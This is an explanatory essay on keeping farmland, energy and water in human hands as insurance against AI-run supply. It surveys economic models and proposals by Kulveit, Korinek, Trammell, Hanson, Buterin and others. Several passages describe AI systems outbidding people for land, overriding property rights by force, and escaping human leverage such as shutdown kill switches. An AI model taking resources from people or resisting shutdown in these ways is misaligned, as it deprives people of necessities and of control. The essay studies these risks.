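# Human-Held Farmland, Energy and Water as Insurance Against Dependence on AI-Run Supply

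## The danger of depending on machines for food, water and power

People need food, water, heat and power to live. In rich countries, few people produce any of these for themselves. Most buy them with wages and rely on workers at farms, mills, power stations and waterworks to produce and deliver them. If artificial intelligence (AI) systems come to do most of the work in an economy, people may lose those wages. The farms and waterworks may also become AI-run supply, meaning production and delivery of necessities that AI systems operate and that people cannot readily operate without them.

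One proposed protection is for people to keep their own farmland, generators, water sources and stockpiles, either as a backup to the ordinary economy or as the basis of separate communities that feed themselves. As with insurance, the owners give up some income every year so that they can still eat if the usual supply fails or becomes too expensive.

The worry is greatest for a future with a digital majority, meaning a population of AI systems or other digital minds that outnumbers biological humans and does most of the work. Such a population would need electricity, metals and sites for its machines, but not food.

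### How people could go hungry in a rich economy

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how people could lose influence over their own societies without any sudden seizure of power by machines. It gives the example of a cup of coffee, which someone in a rich city can reliably buy because farmers, shippers and baristas all gain by supplying it. They gain because the customer has money, which comes mainly from working. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and payment for labour has made up about 60% of that output for over a century. Once AI systems do the work more cheaply, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and the customer can no longer count on being able to buy the coffee.

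People might still live comfortably in the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They would live on returns from capital, government transfers or a universal basic income, and would keep enough purchasing power that everyone could still eat. But AI systems would make more and more of the economic decisions, and most production would end up serving the operation of other AI systems.

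Absolute disempowerment is the harsher outcome, in which people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich by the usual measures. It could happen if AI systems, or companies run by them, outbid people for the land, energy and raw materials people need to eat and keep warm. The owner of a field leases it to whoever pays most. Land is a fixed factor, meaning that investment cannot increase its quantity, so new demand mostly raises its price. The economist Anton Korinek has modelled this mechanism formally.

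Competition for land can raise the price of food, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a hectare yields 5 tonnes of wheat a year, rents for $300, and costs another $700 to sow, tend and harvest. The grower breaks even at (300 + 700) ÷ 5 = $200 a tonne. If a company offers $5,000 a year to cover the hectare with solar panels for a data centre, the grower must match that rent to keep the field, and the break-even price becomes (5,000 + 700) ÷ 5 = $1,140 a tonne. Even if robots cut the other costs to zero, rent alone would come to $1,000 a tonne. A few data centres on poor soil would not raise prices this far, which would happen only if the new bidders wanted so much land that growers had to compete with them for the hectares they need.

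Another danger in the paper is that supply chains serving humans fall out of use. A flour mill or a fertiliser works has to cover the cost of its buildings and machinery, so its owner closes it if sales fall too low. As human customers account for a smaller share of spending, more of these businesses might turn to serving AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect the change to come unevenly. Goods that take many resources to make would rise in price, and some necessities would later become effectively unavailable, while entertainment and other products of cheap machine thinking might be abundant. This could hurt even people with savings, since money is of little use when no business nearby still supplies what they need.

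The paper also describes people losing all ability to follow or take part in economic decisions. It compares them to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". This danger is separate from hunger, because it can affect people who have enough to eat.

Kulveit and colleagues reason from incentives about what might happen, and nobody has yet observed AI systems pricing a population out of its food. Governments could prevent this by reserving farmland for food or by taxing AI companies and distributing the proceeds. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have looked after their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to. Past regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually broke down because they ran on human labour,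 a limit that an economy running without people would lack. This argument shows that governments would have a weaker incentive to act, but not that voters would fail to act while they still had the power to.

### How far AI runs farms, grids and waterworks today

On farms, people use AI mostly for planning and paperwork. In a 2026 survey of 5,500 farmers in ten countries, 17% used generative AI (which writes text and answers questions) for farm tasks, according to McKinsey's *Global Farmer Insights* (2026). Only 4% paid for it, and 6% named it as a source they trusted for decisions, while 56% named agronomists as a top influence. The same survey found very little use of robots on farms, according to Bloomberg News' *Farmers are embracing AI more than any other tech, McKinsey says* (2026). In a separate survey of more than 1,400 farmers in the United States and Canada, 14% used AI tools, according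 to Farming Portal's summary, *2026 State of the Farm Report Examines Early AI Use*. Among the larger farms in that group, half used the tools for business or financial analysis and a quarter for predicting yields or advising on crops.

Some machines can work a field alone. A company manager explained in AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025) that a farmer can drive one of John Deere's large tractors into a field he has already mapped, set the tillage depth and leave while the tractor finishes the job. John Deere (2026) has since extended the option to more of its tillage tools.

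Cost is holding back driverless farm machines. *Are Autonomous Farm Machines Economically Ready Yet?* (Fiechter and Strine, 2026) reports on a model of a Midwestern corn and soybean farm that compared the price of driverless machinery and its software fees with the wages it saves. In the model, wages had to pass $140 an hour before driverless equipment earned more than ordinary equipment. The exception was a farm that could not find any workers and had to choose between driverless machines and idle land. Dependence may well come first to such farms, because they have no human crew to fall back on.

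California's grid operator handles more than 500 new requests a day to take generators out of service. AI agents now check the next day's requests each night before staff arrive, and human reviewers see the evidence and make the final decision. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026), which describes this system, was written by an executive of the company that built the software, so its praise for the results should be treated with some caution. *Market Insight*, a summary by the consultancy Verdantix, similarly reports that AI is spreading in forecasting and planning, but that few utilities let it control the grid in real time.

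Regulators do not have a full picture of how utilities use AI either. Walton (2026) reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that New York's regulators opened an audit of AI in electric, gas and water utilities on 17 September 2026. The order gave utilities 60 days to list every use, according to the longer text in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Known uses include predicting outages and analysing drone pictures of trees near power lines. The risks the regulators named include "functional brittleness", a tendency to fail in unusual conditions.

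Water treatment in South Korea comes closest to AI-run supply. At the plants of K-water, the state water company, AI controls all eight treatment processes, from the intake of raw water to dosing with ozone. Shin's *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (2025) describes a system in which sensors measure the incoming water, models predict the treatment it needs every one to five minutes, and the system sets valves and chemical doses itself. Human operators took more than half an hour to respond to a sudden change. The models are fairly simple statistical ones, trained on one to three years of each plant's records, so this degree of automation did not require anything like superhuman AI. K-water tried the system at its Hwaseong plant and then extended it to 43 plants. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, reports that the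 plant adjusts to muddy water after heavy rain with no manual intervention.

Busan began a similar project for its waterworks in April 2026, according to Busan Metropolitan City's *Mayor Park Heong-joon* (2026). American waterworks are far behind. AWWA's *Infrastructure replacement, financing remain top challenges for water industry* (2026) reports on a trade survey in which 56% of respondents expected some benefit from generative AI and 49% had no policy governing its use. Another survey, of 100 water professionals, found almost no AI used to manage pipes and equipment, according to WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026).

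Even the Korean plants may not count as AI-run supply in the strict sense. K-water added the AI to plants that people already operated, so the answer depends largely on whether the staff could still run one by hand.

### Owning a well and being able to run it

A village could own its well and still lose access to the water if it doesn't control the pump. The well might have an electric pump run by software that belongs to a distant company, needs a new licence every month and takes its settings from an AI system on that company's servers. If the licence lapsed, the taps would run dry and the villagers would have no way to raise the water, even though they still legally owned the well. Adding a hand pump to the same well would help them more than strengthening the deed.

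Human-held property here means property that people own and can operate without the consent of AI systems. The skill to operate it is no safer on its own than ownership is. Tenant farmers, for example, may know a field thoroughly and still lose it when the lease ends.

American farmers have faced a version of the village's problem. According to the FTC, the US competition regulator, Deere makes the only software tools that can perform every electronic repair on its machines, and for years it supplied them only to its authorised dealers. A farmer who owned a tractor outright could still need a dealer's software to make it accept a new electronic part, or to restart it after its emissions controls had shut it down. The FTC and several states sued Deere, and under a settlement that the FTC dates to 8 July 2026, the company must offer farmers and independent repairers equivalent tools on fair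 terms for ten years. This remedy came from a public authority with power over the company, and farmers still depend on Deere's software, though on better terms.

People can also lose the ability to operate something they still own. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment," in which people stop training for a task because they expect machines to take it over, which makes the takeover more likely. A waterworks could keep its manual controls for decades but lose the last employee who knew how to use them.

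### Stockpiles, standby capacity and enclaves

A stockpile is a store of finished goods that runs down with use, such as a town silo holding a year's wheat. Its owners need to do little beyond keeping the grain dry and having some means of milling it. A stockpile works well for a short interruption, but if land prices rise permanently, a year's wheat will still feed the town for only a year.

Standby capacity is land and equipment that people keep ready to produce but do not use at full scale in normal times. A county might keep a few hundred hectares under grass, with seed in a cold store and tractors in a shed, and have a crew plough and sow one field each spring to stay in practice. Unlike the silo, this land could feed people indefinitely. Wheat takes months to grow, so the county would also need a stockpile to last until the first harvest. It would also need inputs, the things that production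 consumes or wears out: seed, fertiliser, fuel, spare parts and, for a modern tractor, software. If the tractors need a remote licence to start, the county is in the same position as the village with the well.

An enclave is a community that always produces its own necessities and trades little for them. For example, the residents of a valley might grow and mill their own grain every year and draw power from a small dam they maintain. They wouldn't have to switch to local production in an emergency, and their skills would stay in daily use. But in good years as well as bad, they would bear an efficiency cost, which is the income people give up by producing something themselves instead of buying it more cheaply. The valley might still sell cheese and buy medicine, so an enclave is much less strict than autarky, which means living without any trade with outsiders.

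### What the disagreement is about

People who think about this danger take four broad positions. Some want people to hold productive capacity directly, because those who grow their own food can't be priced out of it. Others want people to own shares in the AI economy and buy food with the returns, because supplying themselves would mean giving up income that could buy far more food than they could produce. A bleaker view is that separation protects nobody, because AI systems powerful enough to cut off a community's supplies could just as easily take its land or ruin its climate. Advocates of food sovereignty, a movement with roots among small farmers' organisations, say people have a right to control their food, whether or not doing so is profitable.

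They part on four questions:

- Does being able to feed oneself improve a bargain? In theory people get better terms when they have a good outside option, which is what a party gets if it walks away. That helps only if the other side wants something from them and cannot simply take it.
- Could a human community physically supply itself? It would need enough land and water per person, and also the spare parts and fertiliser that most farms now buy from far away.
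- What would it cost? A silo and a self-sufficient valley differ enormously in price, and the case for shares rests largely on that expense.
- Would human ownership last? Owners can sell under pressure or lose land to debt and taxes, and governments can take it from them by law or by force.

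## The case for keeping productive capacity in human hands

A field keeps producing food even if its owner's wages fall to zero. A model by the economist Anton Korinek quantifies this advantage, and working through it shows how much has to be assumed for the argument to hold.

### People and machines living off the same land

*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, a set of conference slides by Korinek (2018), treats people and machines as two populations of the same kind. Both work, and both use up resources to survive and multiply. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," Korinek told the Darden School of Business at the University of Virginia. Economists usually treat people as consumers and machines as things that people buy. Korinek's approach goes back to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that human numbers grow until food runs short. In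 Korinek's version, machines multiply too, and they compete with people for whatever is scarce.

In the simplest form of the model, the economy makes a single good, which both populations consume:

Y = T^a × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−a)

Y is total output and T is the fixed factor, such as land or energy. L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, and A_h and A_m are the amounts of work that one human and one machine can do. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, is the share of output that goes to landowners as rent. Each human needs an upkeep of s_h to survive, and each machine needs s_m.

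In this formula, human and machine work are added together, so machines can do anything people can. Because the amount of land is fixed, each extra worker, human or machine, adds less output than the one before. In a competitive market, a wage equals the output one more worker would add, so wages fall as machines multiply.

### A landless worker and a smallholder

Suppose that a = 1/2, and that a person does one unit of work and needs one unit of output to live (A_h = s_h = 1). Machines do 40 units of work for each unit of upkeep (A_m/s_m = 40). These figures are invented to illustrate the mechanism.

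New machines keep arriving as long as each earns more than its upkeep, so eventually each machine earns exactly its upkeep. At that point, forty units of work earn one unit of output. A person does only one unit of work, so she earns 1/40 of what she needs and starves if she has no land or other income.

Her neighbour owns one unit of land and farms it without machines. His harvest is √(1 × 1) = 1, just enough for one person. This doesn't depend on how productive machines are, so if they become ten times as productive, he still harvests 1, while the landless worker's wage drops to 1/400 of subsistence.

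The landless worker would be in trouble even without machines. With one person for every unit of land, half of each harvest would go to landowners as rent, and the wage would be 1/2. Machines make her position hopeless. If they also owned all the land and the rent went into building more machines, the wage would fall further, to 1/80.

The smallholder's plot also protects only a fixed number of people. If he shares it with another adult, the two harvest √2, or about 1.41, but need 2. A family that divides its land among its children can lose its security without selling any land.

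A landowner could also lease his plot for machine use at ten times the value of what he can grow on it, and the case for owning shares starts from that option.

### Three ways for humans to survive

Korinek's slides also cover a more general economy with many goods, in which machines keep getting more productive. His result is that human wages and human numbers both fall towards zero unless one of three conditions holds:

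- People own everything, including the machines. The result is the same if machines are free but earn only their upkeep, while all the rent on land goes to people. Korinek describes such machines as "emancipated but broke". Once machines are productive enough, they let the land support more people than it could without them.
- Machines have no use for any of the fixed factors that people need to produce their own goods. AI systems that ran entirely in space, for example, would not bid for wheat fields.
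- Human work is essential to something that machines cannot do without. Machines would then have to leave people enough to live on.

It is hard to be confident in any of these. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) give the second some support in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*. They point out that people use only about 0.1% of the energy Earth receives from the sun. They also expect AI systems to want mainly materials such as silicon at first, so people would gain from trading with them. But they think the machines would compete fiercely with people for land and energy as they multiplied.

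Korinek's slides cite programmers' rising pay as a sign that AI was already raising the price of what it needed. That pay would not last if AI systems learned to do the programming. Something similar happened to horses. Korinek noted in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (2019) that they lived alongside people for centuries until tractors made them useless for farm work.

The three-condition result appears in the slides without a proof, and its wording looks too strong. The smallholder in the example survives even though machines own other land, have a use for his field and do not need his labour. Humans would die out only if people like him also lost their land.

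Korinek and Stiglitz explain how that could happen through voluntary sales. People may be less patient than AI systems, and so more willing to give up future income for money now. AI systems may also earn more from a field than any human could, and so offer a price that no human buyer would match. The sellers' descendants would have to live on whatever remained of the money. The population could decline without famine if people could no longer afford the space and schooling they wanted for their children, and so had too few to replace themselves.

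Korinek and Stiglitz propose barring people from transferring their land to AI systems. Owners could then go on using it however high its price rose, which would create what the two call a human "reservation". Energy needs different treatment because people use it up, so Korinek and Stiglitz suggest giving people permanent rights to a regular supply.

### What the smallholder depends on

The smallholder does well partly because the example has only one good, which serves as food, fuel and spare parts. A real farmer has to trade some of his wheat for inputs, and AI-run factories may be the only sellers. If inputs cost him a fifth of his harvest, he needs about 1.56 units of land to feed himself, instead of 1. If they cost half, he needs 4. So even if machines never touch his field, they can still hurt him through the price of fertiliser.

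The example also assumes that human farming stays equally productive. If people forget how to farm, or can no longer get suitable tools and seed, A_h falls and each person needs more land, twice as much if A_h halves.

Above all, the land has to be secure. Korinek and Stiglitz say in a footnote that their proposals assume superintelligent AI would not use its powers to override property rights. Korinek's later slides, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), list superior intelligence and brute force among the ways machines might gain resources outside the market. Reserving land protects against high prices but does not by itself protect against force.

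### From reserved land to taxes

Korinek has returned to the subject several times. The later 2018 slides omit the three conditions but still present the scarcity of fixed factors as the danger. They list three responses: a regular subsistence income, a human reservation with restricted property rights, and steering the direction of technology.

His later work shows how much the bleak result depends on scarce land. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes an economy with advanced AI in which people and machines are again perfect substitutes, but production needs only labour, machines and other capital. Since the economy can always build more machines, no fixed factor limits growth, and people do not compete with machines for limited land. This simplification is reasonable for studying growth but less helpful for food, because wheat needs a great deal of space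 and sunlight.

A newer paper on taxation, Korinek and Lockwood (2026), relies on the state instead of smallholdings. In its most extreme case, an AI entity owns all the capital and spends part of what it produces on its own goals, while people live entirely on a tax on that capital. A heavy tax gives people more now but leaves less capital to tax later. In the simplest version, the best annual rate is 1 − β, where β is the weight people give to consumption a year from now compared with consumption today. If β is 0.96, the best rate is 4%. Under a different but plausible assumption about people's willingness to postpone consumption, and with capital that returns 20% a year, the best rate is about 11%.

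Korinek and Lockwood also favour taxing the rent on fixed factors such as unimproved land, because taxing land does not reduce its supply. Such a tax could ruin the smallholder, whose plot would rent for ten times the value of his harvest. A 10% tax on that rental value would equal everything he grows. A government that wanted both a land tax and human-held farms would have to exempt the farms.

In the taxation model, people can eat only as long as the government can collect from the AI entity and chooses to pass the money on. Korinek and Stiglitz also proposed an income that rises with the price of land and energy as an alternative to the reservation. In theory, the two are equivalent, so the model gives people a reason to have a claim on land but not to farm it themselves. They have a reason to farm it only if they doubt that someone else will keep paying.

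### Degrees of control over capital

Trammell and Ho (2026) discuss that doubt in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots able to do people's jobs. The essay arranges proposals for sharing AGI's proceeds by how much control each gives people over the capital that produces the income.

| Arrangement | What ordinary people control |
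|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing; the owners of robots make a yearly gift to everyone else |
| Universal basic income | Their votes for a government that taxes companies and pays out cash |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Their votes, and through the state, the fund's powers as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own, which pay dividends and may carry votes |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Particular equipment that each owner can redirect, shut down or destroy |

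People who make this case do not think anyone proposes relying on philanthropy. It would last only as long as the rich held one another to it, and a shock or a new agreement among them could end it. But they see a similar weakness in basic income, which depends on the state continuing to support people whose work it no longer needs. Shares are more secure in one respect, because dividends can still reach their owners if a company moves abroad.

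The kill switch is the most extreme version of this idea. It would let people who owned equipment stop production, as workers can today by striking, even after their labour had lost its value. Trammell and Ho admit that the proposal "might sound cartoonish" and that building destruction mechanisms into critical infrastructure could be very dangerous, but they include it to show what tangible control would mean.

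The same essay mentions family farms as something people could buy with a basic income if they wanted more tangible control than shares provide. A farmer can feed himself but has little leverage, because hardly anyone else would notice if he stopped. The power to shut down a data centre gives people leverage but no food, so anyone who wanted both would need both kinds of property. Korinek and Stiglitz doubted that the leverage would last. They wrote that people might keep control of AI systems close to their own intelligence by threatening to turn off the computers, but that against a much more capable system, people would be like a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults.

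It is not obvious why a government should hand out farms if people can buy their own. Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons. Many people might save too little because they are used to living on wages and trusting the state. Widespread ownership might also protect people who own nothing, by making it harder for a few rich owners to dominate everyone else. And the state might be able to hold or equip capital more cheaply than millions of small owners could. The first two reasons fit farmland well, but the third fits less well because much of the appeal of a family farm is that no large institution has to run it.

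Trammell and Ho describe these options without endorsing any, and they say the worry about basic income may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already make large transfers to elderly, disabled and destitute people whose labour the market values little, which is decent evidence that people can keep receiving support when their work isn't needed. But most taxpayers in those countries still work and expect to grow old themselves, so the evidence may not carry over to a society in which hardly anyone's work is needed.

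### How many people should stay independent

Few people would need to farm full-time if the aim were only to survive an occasional failure of AI-run supply. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) calculate how many would be enough under simple assumptions. People in their model either rely on AI or keep the ability to manage without it. Keeping that ability reduces the number of children a person has by a fraction c. AI fails with probability p in each generation, and when it does, only the independent people have children.

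A population grows fastest over the long run when the share of people who don't depend on AI is p/c, capped at 100%, where p is the chance that AI fails in a given generation and c is the cost of independence. If independence costs 30% and the chance of failure is one in ten, a third of people should be independent. If the chance is one in a hundred, the share falls to a thirtieth. This supports keeping some capacity in human hands even when AI-run supply is cheaper and nearly always works.

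The formula measures reproduction rather than welfare, and it assumes an extreme failure in which everyone who relies on AI leaves no descendants. It also treats the danger as a rare, sudden breakdown, but if AI systems gradually outbid people for land, the harm would be permanent.

The model also shows why people might keep too little capacity. As AI becomes more reliable, the pressure to stay independent weakens and the independent share of the population falls. Lo and Zhao assume that humanity's ability to restrict AI systems falls in proportion. In one of their numerical cases, more than 40% of people must be independent before AI systems that comply with human rules outgrow those that serve only themselves, so the third of the population in the example above would not be enough. Lo and Zhao conclude that institutions may have to preserve more independence than individual incentives would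 support. Trammell and Ho's point about widespread ownership is similar, in that one household's independence may benefit people who have none.

### Tools that small groups can run

In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for speeding up the development of technologies that help people defend themselves without giving more power to a central authority. The "d" stands for several words, among them defensive, decentralised and democratic. His models are Switzerland and Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia whose people long lived largely outside the control of states. He contrasts them with feudal Europe, where the lords whose castles protected people also ruled over them.

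Buterin told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he takes seriously both the possibility that AI kills everyone and the possibility that it creates a totalitarian world government. Giving one powerful organisation the job of preventing the first could bring about the second. He therefore wants protection that works without assuming "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

Much of his essay concerns vaccines, clean air and secure information, but it also touches on biological necessities. He calls solar power and batteries "amazing for decentralization and physical resilience". A village with its own panels and batteries can run its pump when the grid fails or its operator cuts the village off. Such equipment is human-held if the villagers can run and repair it themselves. Applying the same reasoning to farmland extends his argument.

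Buterin does not recommend a retreat to simple living. He thinks slowing technology down is unstable because whoever cheats gets ahead. An enclave inspired by his essay would adopt new tools quickly and choose those its members could control. Its safety would also depend on defence being easier than attack. Where attack is easier, Buterin expects either constant danger of catastrophe or a protector who ends up permanently in charge. Having its own solar panels would not protect a village from either outcome.

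The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that defensive tools might take decades to build and spread, while some AI researchers expected superintelligence within about six years of his writing. He responded by adding central measures to the decentralised ones. He supports making people legally liable for harm done with AI, and if that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. In one version, industrial AI chips would stop working unless international bodies approved them every week.

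## The case for owning shares and buying food

Korinek's smallholder can feed himself from one unit of land, but by farming it he turns down rent that would feed ten people. More generally, people who own part of a fast-growing economy could buy their food many times over, so they would do better to hold a wide mix of assets and buy food than to grow wheat by hand. A wide mix also spreads the risk, whereas a single hailstorm can ruin a farm.

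### Leasing the field instead of farming it

The rent follows from the same invented figures as before, with machines doing 40 units of work for each unit of upkeep. On one unit of land, output is the square root of the work done there. Suppose a tenant brings in machines that do M units of work:

1. Output is √M, and one more unit of work adds 1/(2√M).
2. That extra unit of work costs 1/40 in upkeep, so the tenant keeps adding machines until 1/(2√M) = 1/40. At that point √M = 20 and M = 400.
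3. The plot now produces 20, and upkeep takes 400 ÷ 40 = 10.
4. The other 10 is the most a tenant could pay for the land, and competition between tenants pushes the rent up to that level.

The owner would harvest 1 by hand. If he leases the plot, he receives 10, eats 1 and has 9 left. Leasing yields more than hand farming once machines do more than 4 units of work per unit of upkeep. If the machines became twice as productive as in the example, the rent would double to 20 while his harvest by hand stayed at 1.

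This assumes that the tenant pays and that no tax takes the rent first. On average, leasing would match farming even if the tenant paid in only one year out of ten, but the owner needs food every year. If he took his rent as grain and stored it, he could live for nine more years on a single payment, enough to outlast a long default but not a permanent one. If the machines stopped paying and stayed on the land, he would have neither the rent nor the field. If they left, he would still need seed, tools and the skill to farm.

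The choice is less stark for someone with more land. An owner of ten units could farm one and lease nine, for an income of 91 instead of 100.

The calculation also assumes that a rent of 10 buys 10 units of food, which is always true in an economy with only one good. Real food might become more expensive as rents rise. In the earlier wheat example, a hectare yielded 5 tonnes, cost $700 to work and could rent for $5,000 as a solar site. If the owner can buy wheat from elsewhere at $200 a tonne, his rent buys 25 tonnes. But if solar companies bid as much for every wheat field, wheat costs $1,140 a tonne and the rent buys about 4.4 tonnes. Growing his own would also leave him with about 4.4 tonnes, after subtracting costs equal to about 0.6 tonnes from his harvest of 5. Leasing therefore brings in more food only while he can buy cheaper food, either from land that machines don't use or from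 much more productive farms. Korinek's formula allows machines to raise the plot's output twentyfold, but growing wheat takes sunlight as well as work.

### Robin Hanson's retired humans

The economist Robin Hanson has described a future in which people live on assets. In his scenario, the first cheap human-level AI consists of brain emulations, or "ems", computer models of particular human brains. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he predicted that all humans would quickly have to retire, but would collectively be rich and get richer fast. Ems would crowd into a few very dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while".

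Hanson explained the crowding in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* Ems could meet in virtual offices without travelling, so traffic would not limit the size of their cities, and pipes for cooling fluid would fill about half the volume of those cities. Distant farmland would be of little use to them, but that may not stay true for long. Because typical ems would run at 1,000 times human speed, Hanson thought their era might last only one or two calendar years, and he did not claim to know what would follow.

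He told io9 that most humans would need something other than their labour to survive, "like stocks, bonds, real estate, or patents". People without such assets might or might not receive charity, and charity from ems might mainly be the chance to become an em. Because the change could take as little as five years once it began, he advised making sure beforehand that everyone has assets or insurance to cover their needs.

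In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson argues that modest savings today could keep many descendants alive if property rights stay secure. Suppose food costs a person $4,000 a year. At a return of 4%, she needs $100,000 to pay for it indefinitely, but at 20%, which a fast-growing economy might offer, she needs only $20,000. If food became ten times more expensive, she would need $200,000 even at the higher return. Hanson concedes that richer neighbours could outbid people for things in limited supply, such as property with a sea view. People can live without a sea view, but farmland, which they need for food, could become scarce in the same way.

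The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing Hanson's book for Econlib (2016), found this picture more cheerful than Hanson's language suggested. He wrote that robots would "dominate" people no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders. But he rejected Hanson's view that an em economy might double every month. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he argued that the world economy would never double even in a year, because there are too many political, technological and social bottlenecks. Slower growth would not ruin the case for shares, but people would need to start with larger savings.

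### Low wages and high living standards

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, guessed that human wages had about a 1 in 3 chance of crashing below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance of falling below it within 100 years. These are his personal judgements, not the output of a model.

Barnett's reasoning resembles Korinek's, but he pays more attention to timing. At first, AI workers might multiply faster than the factories and railways they use, so each extra worker would add little and wages would drop. New technology could offset this for many years by making all work more productive, but Barnett doubts it could do so forever. Productivity growth of only 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slowed, scarce land and energy would pull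 wages down, as in Korinek's model.

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) reaches a related result without making land the limit. In his model, wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. If a computer could do someone's job for $2 a day, that person would earn about $2 a day.

Barnett separates wages from welfare. He remains broadly optimistic because people whose work is worth almost nothing can still live well on dividends, government support or charity. His exception is a future in which people lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, since they could not then fall back on their wages.

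In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the hopeful case more forcefully. They point to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month. Full automation would put everyone in the position of Qatar's citizens, with AI systems as the workforce. They calculate that if American output and tax revenue rose tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult more than $150,000 a year on average. Even small holdings of capital would probably pay for a comfortable retirement.

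The three wrote this for Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. The comparison with Qatar also leaves out that its citizens stay rich partly because they control the police, the army and the right to expel foreign workers. People might not have comparable power over AI systems.

### People with no shares to live on

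Barnett and his co-writers accept that people who own almost nothing when automation arrives could be very poor or even starve. They think the risk is small for citizens of rich democracies, a minority of the world's population, because those countries have spent a growing share of their income on social support for a century.

Even in the United States, many people could not follow Hanson's advice today. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel report that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% owned no stocks as of 2022. Poorer households that do have wealth often hold much of it in a house, which Trammell and Patel consider an unusually bad way to share in the gains from automation. A cheap house does not help to build robots or generate power, and much of its price reflects closeness to other people, which will matter less when nobody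 commutes to work. Stock-market funds may also miss some of the growth, because private companies, which small investors mostly cannot buy into, now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

Trammell and Patel are less dismissive of land. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres (160 hectares) of pasture in Montana, which might become far more valuable if companies began covering the world with solar panels and robot factories. A household could hold land as one of its assets and collect rent without farming it. Owning land would also protect the household if rising rents made food more expensive. But a household with no savings can buy neither pasture nor shares, so the unequal ownership of capital is a reason to spread assets more widely rather than to favour farms over shares.

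### Comparative advantage and the price of bread

Some economists hope that people will always have work and so will not need assets. They appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain when each specialises in what it can produce by giving up the least of other things, even if one of them is better at everything.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 10,000 circuits or 1,000 baskets, while a person can make one circuit or one basket. Each basket means 10 fewer circuits from the machine but only one fewer from the person. Both gain if the person weaves baskets and sells them for 5 circuits each. In an eight-hour day he earns 40 circuits, instead of the 8 he could have made himself.

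But he also has to eat. If machines would pay 400 circuits to use the land that grows a day's food, the food will cost at least 400 circuits, ten times what he earns. Even if he got the whole gain from the trade by selling each basket for 10 circuits, he would earn only 80, so he would starve despite having a job and benefiting from trade.

Charles Dillon explains in *On comparative advantage and AGI* that comparative advantage shows who should do which task, but not how much they earn for it. About a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished, even though the principle applies to them too. Dillon also cites horses, whose numbers have fallen by 40% worldwide since 1890 and by 90% in Europe. Horses own nothing, so their fate is a better guide to what might happen to landless workers than to shareholders.

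Maxwell Tabarrok is more hopeful about work. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people will keep finding profitable ways to fit in with automated production, which could keep wages up for a long time. It also argues that people will spend their new wealth on human pursuits, but this assumes that they own the wealth.

Trade makes each party better off than it would be alone. A landless worker, who would have no food without trade, can gain from it and still go hungry, while a smallholder who grows just enough to live on can refuse any deal that would leave him with less. Comparative advantage therefore gives more security to people who own something they could live on, provided nobody takes it from them. In a passage quoted in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, points out that comparative advantage did not guarantee that Europeans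 would profit more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land.

### Why digital owners might respect human property

Shareholders who produce nothing need AI systems to have a reason to keep paying them. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), Hanson compared them to someone choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to offer and mainly needs neighbours who respect his savings. Hanson argued that if robots used the same law among themselves as with people, humans' "retirement income" could be safe even when robots were vastly more capable.

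*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* explains how this could work even if the robots aren't kind. It treats law as a standing commitment by a large majority to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit most of the powerful without alerting those who would punish the attempt. The recruits also have to worry that they may be in the next minority to be robbed.

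In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi extends the argument to an economy in which people do no useful work and live entirely on income from what they own. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of private and state wealth, though they could change the constitution and would easily win a war. His main answer is that everyone else would then fear for their own property and stop investing. He wants AI systems to earn wages and own assets so that they have the same fear. Salib and Goldstein (2026) also argue that giving AI systems rights to contract and own property would make conflict less attractive, but Assadi says their argument relies on AI systems wanting to buy human labour, while his does not.

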